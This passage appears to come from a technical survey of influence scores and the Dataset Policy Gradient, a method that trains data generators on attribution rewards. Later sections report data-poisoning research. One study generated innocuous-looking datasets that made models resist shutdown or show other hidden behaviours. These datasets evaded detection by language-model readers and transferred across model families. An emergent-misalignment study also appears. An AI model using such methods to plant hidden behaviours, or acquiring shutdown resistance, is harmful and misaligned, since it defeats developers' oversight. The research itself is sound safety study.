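Opposite signs gave the best average for both models, though the gains were modest. Selecting data by standard influence scores did no better than random selection for Olmo3-7B, so a high score is weak evidence of good training data unless the measurement captures what the trainer wants.

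### Influence, harm and quality

Paulo and colleagues show how much an example's effect can differ from its apparent quality. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. After fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, a model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test prompts. They compared aligned and misaligned answers in their measurement, and retrained the model 12 times for each way of filtering the data.

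| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the safety classifier WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All the examples contained harmful advice, but some contributed much more to the misalignment than others, and WildGuard's ratings captured only part of the difference. Examples that seemed more overconfident or more clearly wrong tended to have higher scores, but the relationship was moderate. A low score didn't mean that an example was safe. Models trained on 5% of the data gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time with one selection of examples, and still 20% of the time with another.

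The scores also depended on the model. For bad advice about cars, most correlations between different models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Filtering one model's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than filtering it with that model's own scores.

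## Using attribution scores as rewards for a data generator

The methods so far score existing texts. These scores can also serve as rewards for a generator, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write texts with higher scores.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each at random according to its predicted probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives π_ω(x), the chance that a generator with parameters ω writes the text x. θ still denotes the parameters of the target model, which trains on the texts. If each text has a reward r(x), training the generator should raise the average reward, Σ π_ω(x) r(x).

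Texts are discrete, so the reward has no slope from one text to the next. The probabilities do change smoothly with ω, however. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of the average reward is

E[r(x) ∇log π_ω(x)]

where E averages over texts that the generator writes. This is a policy gradient, "policy" being the usual term for a model that chooses actions. To estimate it, one samples some texts, multiplies the gradient of each text's log-probability by its reward, and averages. Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) presents it as ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own texts, with each text's loss multiplied by its reward.

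The estimate is noisy. If every reward is positive, for instance, each sampled text becomes more likely just because it was sampled. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards reduces this noise. The subtraction doesn't change the average update, because probabilities add up to 1 and so the average of ∇log π is zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

Older methods often train a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need this second network. The policy writes several texts for the same prompt, and each text's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four texts with rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in a text gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't distinguish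 the useful words in a text from the rest.

GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the policy. It divides each token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, and ignores any further gain once this ratio has moved too far in the rewarded direction. The original version also adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

GRPO calculates a sample's advantage only by comparing it with others in its group, so it often uses many samples per prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). DeepSeekMath used 64, while Thrush and colleagues used four, which makes their baselines rougher. They also set the drift penalty to zero.

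### One reward for a whole dataset

A data generator doesn't naturally get a reward for each text. The target model trains on everything the generator has written, and only then can anyone take the measurement φ. The generator's objective is

F(ω) = E[φ(A(D))]

where D is a dataset of n texts from the generator. Treating the whole dataset as one action gives a valid policy gradient, E[φ(A(D)) Σ ∇log π_ω(x_i)], but every text in D gets the same reward. A useful text in a poor dataset becomes less likely, and a useless one in a good dataset becomes more likely. These mistakes cancel only over many datasets, and each dataset takes a full training run.

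This can still work when the generator has few choices. *Learning to Simulate* (Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker, 2018) trained a policy to choose the settings of a traffic simulator, such as the weather, the length of the road and the mix of car types. The simulator rendered a dataset with those settings, and a new network trained on it to outline cars. The reward was that network's accuracy on real street photographs, and the baseline was a moving average of earlier rewards.

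Tests on new photographs after 600 rounds measured the overlap between the predicted and true car areas, divided by their combined area. The score was 0.579 with the learned settings, 0.480 with random settings and 0.407 with the best settings from a random search. Training on 982 real annotated photographs gave 0.778.

The simulator had only about twenty adjustable numbers, and the reward was given for the settings, not the individual images. Ruiz and colleagues also found ways to get a usable reward with little computation. In a simpler task, counting cars, 20 images per dataset were enough, and so was a single pass through the data. A language model with a billion parameters has far more numbers to adjust using each reward. Thrush and colleagues estimate that rewarding whole datasets could take thousands of times as much computation as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for a language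 model.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Data Usage via Differentiable Rewards*, ran into this problem when they trained a network to weight existing examples. In preliminary experiments, accuracy at the end of training was such a noisy reward that their method did worse than simpler ones. They instead computed a reward for each example as the dot product of its gradient and the gradient of the held-out loss after one update. If the measurement is minus the held-out loss, this reward is the exact score for one SGD step, apart from a factor of the learning rate. Their derivation assumes that the weighting network has no effect on the target's earlier parameters, so it leaves out the network's effects through earlier steps.

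### The Dataset Policy Gradient

The Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG) of Thrush and colleagues drops that assumption by differentiating through all the target's training steps. It also trains a model to write new texts rather than weight existing ones.

1. The generator writes several texts for each prompt in a batch. In the experiments, each prompt asks it to rephrase a Wikipedia article, and it writes four versions of up to 128 tokens.
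2. The target model starts from its original parameters and trains on these texts, with every data weight set to 1.
3. A backward pass through the training run computes the metagradient of the measurement with respect to the data weights.
4. Each text receives its own entry of the metagradient, its exact score, as its reward.
5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the generator.
6. The software discards the trained target model, and the next round begins with new prompts.

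Every text trains the target with a weight of 1, and the weights are included only so that we can take the derivative with respect to them. The measurement has to be a differentiable function of the target's parameters, so it can be a loss on some test text but not, for example, the number of questions answered correctly. The texts can stay discrete because the metagradient differentiates through the target's training and the policy gradient handles the choice of words.

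Resetting the target keeps the task the same from round to round. If the target kept learning, a text that was useful in one round might be worthless in the next because the target had already learned its content.

The largest experiment ran for 200 rounds, with 98,304 rephrases per round. In each round, the target, GPT-2, trained on the rephrases for 96 steps. The generator was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The smallest runs used 1,024 texts and one training step. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) reused the method at about that scale, with 128 prompts and four texts per prompt. Its target took one AdamW step on a fresh LoRA adapter, so resetting the target only meant replacing the adapter.

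### Cross-group batching

Given four rephrases of each of 256 articles, one can build four datasets that each contain one version of every article, and train a separate target model on each set of 256 texts. Alternatively, one can train a single target model on all 1,024 texts, which Thrush and colleagues call cross-group batching. They used this method in nearly all their experiments because it was faster and made little difference to the results.

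Using a single dataset also makes the scores easier to compare, because they all describe the same trained model. If the four versions of an article were in separate datasets, a difference between their scores might come from the other texts in each dataset. The drawback is that similar texts training the target together can lower each other's scores, as two copies in one batch did in the In-Run Data Shapley example. This effect should be slight with small training steps.

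Cross-group batching requires a separate reward for each text. If the whole dataset had a single reward, all four versions would receive it, and GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. Thrush and colleagues therefore had to train on separate datasets in their comparison with dataset-level rewards.

### From probabilities to data weights

A small change to the generator makes some texts more likely and others less likely. To see the effect on the target, one could sample new texts from the changed generator and train again, or keep the old texts and change their weights. A text that the changed generator would produce 1.5 times as often gets a weight of 1.5.

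Let π_old be the generator that wrote the texts. The weights are then w_i = π_ω(x_i)/π_old(x_i), and they define a surrogate for the true objective:

S(ω) = E[φ(A(w, D))], with D drawn from π_old

The texts no longer depend on ω, only the weights do, so the chain rule gives

∇S(ω) = E[Σ (∂φ/∂w_i) w_i ∇log π_ω(x_i)]

For the current generator, every weight is 1 and ∂φ/∂w_i is the exact score of text i. The gradient of the surrogate is therefore the expected sum of each text's score times the gradient of its log-probability, which is an ordinary policy gradient with exact scores as rewards.

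Exact scores are better suited to serving as rewards than to predicting the effects of removing texts, because a policy gradient depends only on what happens when a text becomes slightly more or less likely.

The remaining difference is between generating a text more often and weighting it more heavily. Suppose a text's probability doubles from 1% to 2%, and its training gradient for some parameter is g. In the true objective, the new generator writes the data, so the text contributes 0.02 × g to the average gradient. In the surrogate, reweighting doubles the text's gradient instead, so it contributes 0.01 × 2g, which is the same. But the text's contribution to the average squared gradient is 0.02 × g² in the true objective and 0.01 × (2g)² = 0.04g² in the surrogate. The two objectives therefore have the same mean training gradient but different second moments, so the target's training is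 noisier in one than in the other.

### A generator with two values

Suppose the generator writes two numbers, each of which is 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The target has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0. We train it with one SGD step, using a learning rate of 0.1 and the loss ½(θ − x)² summed over the two numbers x. The generator should raise the measurement, −½(θ − 2)².

The step moves θ to 0.1 times the sum of the two numbers, and the exact score of a number x is 0.1x(2 − θ). The slope of the log-probability with respect to p is 1/p for a 3 and −1/(1 − p) for a 1, so at p = 0.5 it is 2 for a 3 and −2 for a 1. The table compares two estimates of how fast the measurement rises with p. The first rewards both numbers with the measurement minus its average (−1.29). The second rewards each number with its own score minus the average score (0.31).

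| Numbers written | Chance | Trained θ | Measurement | Scores | Estimate from one reward | Estimate from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25% | 0.2 | −1.62 | 0.18, 0.18 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 3 | 50% | 0.4 | −1.28 | 0.16, 0.48 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 and 3 | 25% | 0.6 | −0.98 | 0.42, 0.42 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| Average | | 0.4 | −1.29 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The true derivative is 0.64, and estimates from the single reward match it on average. But half the time the generator writes one of each number, and the single reward then doesn't show which one helped. The attribution scores show that the 3 helped more. Estimates from the scores average 0.56, which is 12.5% too low, but their standard deviation is only 0.08, compared with 0.64 for the single reward.

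The whole error comes from the second moment. The average θ adds 0.64 to the derivative in both objectives. The measurement also falls when θ varies more between datasets. At p = 0.5, writing 3 slightly more often leaves that variation unchanged, but putting more weight on each 3 and less on each 1 moves the two possible contributions further apart, which increases the variation and lowers the derivative by 0.08.

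The error shrinks with smaller steps, to about 1% of the true derivative at a learning rate of 0.01. It also shrinks with more texts. If the generator writes 1,024 numbers and the target averages their losses, with a learning rate of 0.2 to keep the average step the same, the error drops from 0.08 to 0.00016. The noise in the score-based estimate falls to about 0.0025, while that in the single-reward estimate rises to about 0.9.

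### The error bound

Thrush and colleagues prove a general version as their Theorem 3.1. Suppose the target trains for T steps of SGD with batch size B and learning rate η. Under their smoothness assumptions, the gap between the gradients of the true objective and the surrogate, at any current generator, is at most of order

O(η^(1/4) B^(−1/2) + √(ηT))

The O hides constants that depend on the generator, the loss and the measurement. The proof has four steps.

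1. It replaces each SGD run with a continuous random process, which drifts along the average gradient while noise shakes it. Fontaine, De Bortoli and Durmus (2020), in *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart*, had bounded the error of this replacement. For a fixed learning rate it is of order √η/B + η, up to a logarithmic factor.
2. The processes for the true objective and the surrogate have the same drift but different noise. If the loss is convex, the drift never pushes them apart, so their distance is at most √(ηT) times the difference in noise.
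3. If the trained parameters are close, so are the measurements.
4. If two smooth functions differ by at most ε within a distance r of some point, their gradients at that point differ by at most 2ε/r + Lr, where L bounds the curvature. Choosing the best r turns an error of ε into one of order √ε, which is how √η/B becomes η^(1/4)B^(−1/2). The noise difference is itself proportional to r, so the division by r cancels and √(ηT) survives unchanged.

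The theorem defines T as the number of steps, but in the proof it is a length of continuous time, and the run ends at step T/η. A run of N steps therefore has T = ηN, so the noise term becomes √(η · ηN) = η√N instead of √(ηN). This is smaller when the learning rate is below 1, so the printed bound is looser than the one the proof supports.

One of the SGD runs used a learning rate of 0.000512, 96 steps and batches of 1,024. For that run, the batch term is 0.005, and the noise term is 0.22 if T means steps or 0.005 if T means time. None of these numbers is a percentage error, because the constants are unknown. The noise term probably also overstates the gap because it doesn't contain B, even though averaging over a larger batch makes the training gradient less noisy, as in the example with 1,024 numbers.

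The constants also depend on how long training lasts. Fontaine and colleagues stress that bounds of this kind keep the two processes close only up to a fixed time, so the theorem guarantees little about long runs.

### The assumptions and the experiments

The proof requires a convex loss with bounded gradients, which a language model does not have. Without convexity, the drift can enlarge a small difference between the two processes at every step. This may matter little in short runs. Even if a difference grows by 0.5% per step, as in Lee and colleagues' pretraining run, it becomes only 1.6 times as large over 96 steps.

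Another assumption is that the training gradient varies from text to text by at least some minimum amount in every direction of parameter space. GPT-2 violates this because it has separate parameters for each of 1,024 positions, and texts limited to 128 tokens never use most of them. One could leave those parameters out, but the smallest remaining variation could still be tiny in a model with over 100 million parameters, and the bound grows as that variation shrinks.

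The most important mismatch between the theorem and the experiments is the optimiser. The theorem covers SGD, but the generators reliably reached their targets only when the target model trained with Adam. The theorem can't explain that difference, because it only compares two gradients and doesn't guarantee that following either one will succeed.

Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam, but their proof doesn't carry over directly because it relies on both processes having the same drift. A mismatch in the second moment only changes how widely runs scatter around that drift under SGD, but it also changes the drift itself under Adam. This can be seen in the continuous version of Adam that Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derived in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. They derived it for training in which noise dominates the gradient,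 so the average of squared gradients in Adam's denominator depends mostly on the noise.

The continuous picture also doesn't fit a single Adam step from a fresh state, which is how the target trained in some of the experiments. The guarantee from Malladi and colleagues applies only after an initial period of training, because the first steps are too erratic. In the two-number example, a single step from a fresh state with a learning rate of 0.1 would move θ to about 0.1 whatever the generator wrote, because training on either 1 or 3 increases θ. The true derivative and the surrogate's would both be almost zero, so the generator would learn almost nothing. In a real model, the useful signal has to come mainly from parameters that some texts would increase and others would decrease.

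The generator's update differs from the theory too. The theorem assumes a plain policy gradient, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group. Four rephrases with scores of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1 get the same advantages as four with scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6, so an article whose wording hardly changes the score affects the update as much as one whose wording changes it a lot. This helps in practice because exact scores can be extremely small or large, and GRPO ignores their overall scale. But the resulting update no longer estimates the surrogate's gradient, even on average. Thrush and colleagues could not measure how far it was from the true gradient, because computing that gradient required too much computation in all of their experiments.

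## What data generators trained on exact scores learned to do

Thrush and colleagues tested DPG on five goals. Three concern the target model's weights, and nobody knows in advance what training text would be useful for them. The other two reward a lower loss on a known text, so people can tell whether the generator is making progress by reading its output.

| Goal | Target model | Training steps per round | Generator updates |
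|---|---|---|---|
| A QR code in the output weights | GPT-2 | 96 | 200 |
| An image of "67" in the output weights | GPT-2 | 1, 8 or 96 | 3,840, 480 or 40 |
| Smaller output weights | GPT-2 | 1, 8 or 96 | 960, 120 or 10 |
| Lower loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian stories | Llama 3.2 Instruct | 1 | 120 |
| Lower loss on a 32-character identifier | Llama 3.2 Instruct | 1 | 360 |

The generator always started as Llama 3.2 Instruct. Its prompt told it to rephrase a Wikipedia article and keep all the content. The prompt never mentioned the goal, so the generator could learn about the goal only from the rewards.

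The two main baselines were a method that computed exact scores with SGD instead of Adam as the target's optimiser, and a "naive" method that gave each dataset a single reward. Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for the target in these baselines but didn't tune Adam's, so any advantage from tuning went to the baselines.

### Images in the weights

GPT-2's output matrix turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. For the QR code, Thrush and colleagues took a 21 × 21 corner of this matrix and subtracted its original values from its values after training. An increase counts as one colour and a decrease as the other. If d is the change in a weight and y is +1 or −1 depending on the colour the pixel should have, the loss for that pixel is

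ln(1 + exp(−20yd))

and the generator's goal was to lower the average over all 441 pixels. After 200 updates, its texts trained GPT-2 into a state where the corner showed a scannable QR code.

This experiment ran only once, without a test on unseen articles. The listed settings also imply that every round used the same 24,576 articles. QR codes have error correction, so a code can be scannable even if some of its pixels are wrong.

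Rephrased encyclopedia articles can draw a picture because of how training updates the model's output layer. Each weight in this layer connects a token k, to which the model gives probability p_k, with one number h_j in the model's internal state. Under SGD, the weight moves in proportion to (1 − p_k)h_j if k is the next token in the text, and to −p_kh_j if it isn't. The first 21 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are punctuation marks and the digits 0 to 5, so small changes in where a text uses commas or digits could push these tokens' weights up or down. Since Adam's steps depend little on gradient size, a slight but consistent push can be enough to set a pixel. Thrush and colleagues didn't examine which features of the texts carried the image.

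With a learning rate of 0.000005, 96 Adam steps can move a weight by only about 0.0005. Over changes this small, the loss is almost linear, and even a perfect image lowers it only from 0.693 to about 0.688. Pushing a correct pixel further increases the reward nearly as much as correcting a wrong one, which may be why the generators often stopped before reaching a perfect image.

The smaller "67" image, with 6 × 7 pixels, allowed more comparisons. Each version of DPG used about 3.9 million texts in total, and every test trained GPT-2 for 96 steps on rephrases of unseen articles. Random signs would get half of the 42 pixels right on average. Only Adam with 96 steps per round produced a perfect image. Its first run came close, and a second run with different articles got every pixel right.

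Using more steps per round tended to give better images and steadier progress, but the relationship was weak. The test also favoured the 96-step version, whose rewards measured the effect of exactly 96 steps of training. The one-step version had 96 times as many generator updates, but these did not make up for rewards that measured the effect of only one step.

### Smaller weights and stranger texts

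The third goal was to lower the ℓ² norm of the whole output matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Only training on Adam's scores led to reasonable progress. With one step per round, progress stopped early. All the final differences were small because 96 steps can barely move each weight.

The texts changed much more in this experiment than in the image one. Thrush and colleagues print samples for an article about Timo Gottschalk, a German rally co-driver. At the end of training, the generator trained on the "67" image still wrote mostly coherent prose, but it didn't always paraphrase the article faithfully. One sample calls Gottschalk a firefighter, and another asks for the article as if the prompt had not included it. A small model makes such mistakes even without this training, and we can't tell from samples for one article whether the training made them more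 common.

The generator trained to shrink the weights ended up writing gibberish. By round 48 its sample mixed unrelated words, fragments of code and several alphabets. The final sample still mentioned Gottschalk but made no sense.

The reward did not discourage this, because DPG scored only the effect on the measurement and the drift penalty was zero. By contrast, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a rephrasing model with separate rewards for quality, faithfulness and influence, plus a small drift penalty.

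### Learning to write in another language

The goal of the language experiments was to lower the loss on translations of LAMBADA, a collection of short passages from fiction. Thrush and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each of the four languages, with 2,320 passages for the rewards and another 2,320 for the final test. They used a language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to identify which language the generator was writing in.

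With Adam's scores, the generator switched to the right language in all four experiments. In the samples from the Spanish run, the style changed before the language did. A short biography of an Armenian politician became an interview, then an English story with dialogue, then a story in a mixture of English and Spanish. The last sample was a mostly Spanish story with nothing recognisable from the biography. The generator had learned to imitate the target passages, so "rephrasing in a new language" overstates how much of the original it kept.

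No other reward reliably taught the right language. The naive baseline got four rewards per round, or 480 over the whole run, compared with 122,880 for DPG. The baseline might work with far more computation.

Three further baselines rewarded each text either for resembling the target passages or for its language. One used fastText, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is in a given language. The Spanish generator briefly seemed to translate its rephrases, but it soon collapsed into repeating phrases such as "en el año". Such repetition scores highly on a language classifier but would teach a target model little about Spanish fiction, so exact scores would reward it less. A drift penalty might also have prevented the collapse.

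Thrush and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 Instruct on 10 million tokens from each finished generator, mixed with some ordinary web text. Training took about 150 steps, although the rewards had covered only one step. The table gives the perplexity on the test passages.

| Training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Web text | 125.8 | 209.6 | 90.4 | 133.5 |
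| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Naive reward | 132.0 | 228.6 | 96.7 | 138.4 |
| fastText reward | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| SGD scores | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Adam scores | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Direct fine-tuning on LAMBADA | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

On a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to the loss, data from the Adam-trained generators achieved 66% to 77% of the improvement from direct fine-tuning. Anyone who only wanted a model to handle Spanish stories would do better to train it on the stories, which the method needs for its rewards anyway. The experiment is more useful as a check that the rewards lead to a recognisable answer.

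Surprisingly, data from the SGD-trained generators was in the wrong language but still achieved 27% to 55% of the improvement. Extra training alone can't explain this, because texts from the untrained generator made perplexity worse in all four languages. One possible reason is style. The Adam-trained Spanish generator learned to write stories before it switched to Spanish, and the SGD-trained generators may have learned to write stories without switching languages. Training on English dialogue and narrative could help a multilingual model predict similar passages in Spanish. But this is a guess, because Thrush and colleagues print no samples from the SGD-trained generators.

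The benefit also carried over to a model the generators weren't trained for. With the Adam data, the base version of Llama 3.2, which has no instruction tuning, went from 163.0 to 20.2 on Spanish and from 93.1 to 35.0 on German. The benefit also held across software, since the rewards came from a JAX version of the target and these tests used PyTorch. But this is a fairly easy form of transfer, because the base and instruction-tuned versions are close relatives and almost any language model should learn something about Spanish stories from training on them. Thrush and colleagues didn't test whether the texts that draw an image in GPT-2 would draw it in another model.

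### Discovering an identifier

The last experiment rewarded a lower loss on a 32-character UUID, a random-looking string of digits and letters that software uses as a label. The UUID appeared nowhere in the generator's initial output. The generator had almost no chance of guessing it outright, because each character has 16 options, which makes about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings.

Exact scores make the search possible because they can reward partial progress. Training on a string that has the right format, or shares a few characters with the identifier, can lower the target's loss. The generator's samples gradually came to resemble the identifier. At round 59 the generator was still summarising the article. By round 109 it was writing rows of zeros separated by hyphens, and by round 159 it was writing strings that shared long fragments with the final answer. From round 209 it began its output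 with the identifier and then solved an unrelated maths problem. With SGD scores or the naive reward, no part of the identifier became more common.

All the information about the identifier came through the rewards, so letting others train against a secret measurement text's scores could leak the text. This is an inference from one experiment with a short string, and recovering a long document would be much harder.

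### What the comparison with SGD shows

Thrush and colleagues conclude that full metagradients are critical for training the generator. But in the language and identifier experiments, both versions of the score used one step and differed only in the terms that Adam adds to the plain dot product. Differentiating through a long run therefore can't explain Adam's advantage there.

These two experiments also give the clearest comparison, because one can judge the generator's texts directly. In the weight experiments, versions scored with SGD also used SGD to train GPT-2 in the final test, so a poor result could mean either that the rewards produced bad texts or that SGD trained GPT-2 poorly on them.

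Trying 14 learning rates probably helped the one-step SGD version less than one might expect. When the step is small, changing the learning rate multiplies every score by almost the same factor, and GRPO largely cancels that factor.

The perplexity results also show that plain dot products contained useful information. In the language tests, which used Adam, data from SGD-trained generators beat every baseline without exact scores in all four languages. This conflicts with the introduction, where Thrush and colleagues write that such data did not make the target perform well, even when the target later trained with Adam. The ablation therefore shows that plain dot products gave a weaker reward than Adam's scores, but not that they were useless.

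The ablation also left out some rewards based on one step, such as a cosine, which would have removed the dot product's bias towards large gradients. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) rewards a generator of coding tasks with the cosine between each task's gradient and a validation gradient, and *INFUSER* (2026) uses an influence score that accounts for the optimiser.

### Hidden effects and data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting training data that gives a model some property its developer doesn't want. Thrush and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could make such attacks subtler. In the "67" experiment, for example, someone reading the texts would see clumsy encyclopedia articles and have no reason to suspect an image. A filter that checks each text for quality or harmful content could also miss the effect, because the effect depends on many texts combined.

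The image is harmless, however, and the conditions were ideal for hiding it. The experimenters had the target's original weights, knew its optimiser and learning rate, and trained it only on the generated texts. An outsider who slips some texts into a large training set would usually control much less. None of the image experiments tested whether the effect survives when the generated texts are mixed with other data.

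Hidden effects can also depend on which model is trained on the data. *Subliminal Learning* reports that a model trained on number sequences generated by a model that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too, but only if both started from the same base model.

### From weights to behaviour

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* used DPG to target a model's behaviour, where earlier work had targeted its weights. It tested the method independently on different models, but did not repeat the original experiments. The team wanted ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, answering as if in the nineteenth century, or steering people towards academic careers. A language model judged whether each behaviour was present. Because that judgement has no derivative, the team replaced it with a differentiable measure of how much more likely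 the target model was to give reference answers that showed the behaviour than neutral ones.

The generator, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrote answers to questions from Stack Exchange. Its prompt didn't name the behaviour, and rewrites containing certain telltale words received no more reward than unusable ones. In a preliminary experiment on academic careers, models trained on the generator's data averaged 0.156 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for models trained on data from the untrained generator. When the generator rewrote data from two other collections instead, scores stayed at about the same level as with the untrained generator.

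The measurement improved over training for all eight behaviours, but the behaviour itself peaked earlier and then declined. The peak came between rounds 20 and 50 for seven of them and at round 90 for resisting shutdown. By round 100, academic careers had fallen from 0.163 to 0.077. The team therefore chose the checkpoint that showed the most of the actual behaviour for each goal and drew 256 datasets from it.

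Of these 2,048 datasets, 882 passed checks by a second, stronger judge that the search had not used. That count probably overstates the success rate, because the team later found that ordinary training data could also push some behaviours above the threshold. The team adopted a stricter rule for its next release.

The intended behaviour of a DPG dataset was hard to identify by reading it. Three language models read each dataset and tried to pick its intended behaviour from a list of eight. All three did worse on DPG's datasets than on those from every other method except one, which had only four datasets. Many of the datasets caused more than one side effect, so some wrong answers may have named a real one.

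Many side effects also appeared in models that the search had not used. Of all 6,575 datasets, 72% produced their intended behaviour in all five other models tested, which came from the Llama and Qwen families. Among the datasets whose behaviour all three language models had missed, the figure was 53%. These figures combine DPG with other ways of making datasets, so DPG's own rate could be higher or lower. They suggest that, for some behaviours, an attacker would not need access to the exact model that will train on the data.

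## Other systems that select or generate data by influence

The Dataset Policy Gradient rewards a generator only with exact attribution scores. Other systems differ in which score they use, what they adjust to raise it, and how they keep the optimiser from settling on data that scores well but is useless for training.

*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that writes instructions for a data generator, and *INFUSER* trains one that writes exam questions. Engstrom and colleagues use metagradients to choose among existing examples. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) chooses problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct.

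| System | Score | What the score changes | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | The LESS cosine, with Adam's rescaling | A writer of rubrics | Checks that each text is valid |
| *INFUSER* | A one-step cosine, with Adam's rescaling | A writer of questions | New scores as the target model learns |
| Engstrom and colleagues | A metagradient at one late training step | The number of copies of each example | Real examples and repeated retraining |
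| Zhu and colleagues | A cosine between compressed policy gradients | The choice of problems | Problems with checkable answers |

### Training a writer of rubrics

Fan and colleagues start from documents about medicine or the humanities and social sciences. The prompter, a model with eight billion parameters, reads a document and writes a rubric listing the qualities a good question and answer about it should have. A much larger generator, Qwen3-235B, follows the rubric to write one question and answer. The target model, Qwen3-8B-Base, later trains on the results. Only the prompter learns from the rewards, so the generator can be a model whose weights are private, such as GPT-4.1.

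The influence score is the LESS cosine, computed on a copy of the target that has trained briefly on some early synthetic data. The reward for a rubric is

R = V · S − 0.1(1 − V)

where V is 1 if the question and answer pass automatic checks on format, triviality and safety, and 0 if they don't. S is the influence score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A valid pair therefore always earns more than an invalid one. But if the rescaling covers one batch at a time, it also hides the sign of the score. In a batch where every pair would harm the target, the least harmful would still get a reward of 1.

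GRPO then compares five rubrics for the same document and penalizes drift from the original prompter. During training, the prompter's rubrics became more specific and stayed closer to the source document.

Fan and colleagues compared their data with nine public fine-tuning datasets on six humanities and general benchmarks, and with five other datasets on six medical benchmarks. Their data gave the best result on three of the humanities and general benchmarks and one medical benchmark, and tied for best on another. These comparisons are weak evidence about the influence score, because the datasets also differ in size, subject and the model that generated them.

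### Training a writer of questions

*INFUSER* trains the target model, called the solver, along with the generator. Both start as the same model, either Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3-8B-Base. In each of 100 rounds, the generator reads 128 textbook passages and writes eight multiple-choice questions, with answers, about each. The solver attempts every question eight times and receives a reward each time its answer matches the generator's. *INFUSER* doesn't check the generator's answers, so a wrong one can teach the solver something false.

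The main protection is a set of 800 science questions with known answers. The solver doesn't train on them, but their gradient defines what counts as useful. The generator's reward for a question is

s = cos(∇J, Γ), where Γ = g / (√v̂ + ε)

J is the solver's accuracy on the 800 questions, and g is the policy gradient from its attempts at the generated question. v̂ is Adam's corrected second moment, calculated as if this question were the only one in the batch. The formula leaves out Adam's running average of past gradients because that average is the same for every question and doesn't indicate which one is better. The score also doesn't account for any later training steps.

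A question with a formatting error gets a reward of 0. Since influence scores can be negative, such a question gets a higher reward than a correctly formatted one that would make the solver worse.

*INFUSER* also changes GRPO's normalisation, which gives tiny, noisy differences within a group as much weight as large ones. The modified version divides by the group's spread plus the average spread across the batch:

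advantage = (s − group mean) / (group spread + average spread)

If the average spread is 1, a group with a spread of 0.1 gets advantages with a standard deviation of 0.09, and a group with a spread of 3 gets advantages with a standard deviation of 0.75. GRPO would give the advantages in both groups a standard deviation of 1.

The generated questions improved during training. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, agreed with the generator's answers 64.5% of the time at the start and 70.3% after 90 rounds, while the untrained 8B model's agreement fell from 59.5% to 56.7%. The questions had become harder for the 8B model but clearer or more accurate for GPT-5.4, although nearly a third of the answers still didn't match GPT-5.4's.

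However, the average influence score fell from between 0.001 and 0.002 to close to zero within about 20 rounds. *INFUSER* attributes the drop to the solver quickly learning what the current questions teach, which makes similar questions less useful. In a control run with the solver and the passages held fixed, the smoothed score rose from 0.00045 to 0.00082.

The 8B solver had a higher average in general reasoning than four other self-training methods. Only two of those methods have averages for medicine, for coding, and for mathematics and physics. The 8B solver beat both in all three areas, but by under half a point in medicine and coding. The 4B solver led only in general reasoning and coding.

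In *SEAL* (2025), a model writes its own training data, trains on it, and receives a reward based on its measured performance afterwards, without using attribution. This reward includes effects that a first-order score would miss, but it has the usual drawbacks of a single reward for a whole dataset.

### Adjusting the dataset directly

Engstrom and colleagues select from existing examples instead of training a writer. They start from a random selection and track how many copies of each example the training set contains. In each round, they train a model on the current set and compute a metagradient. They then choose a random share of the counts and increase each by one if more copies of that example should lower the loss on a target set, or decrease it by one if more copies should raise the loss. The next round trains on the new set, so each round's scores only need to predict the effect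 of that round's changes.

They tested this on DataComp-small, a competition to select training data for a model of images and captions. The training procedure is fixed, and the score is an average over 38 benchmarks. Their selection beat the previous best by about as much as the previous best had beaten random data, and it took the lead within a few rounds. The target set came from spare examples of the benchmark tasks, so the method had direct information about the tasks it would be scored on.

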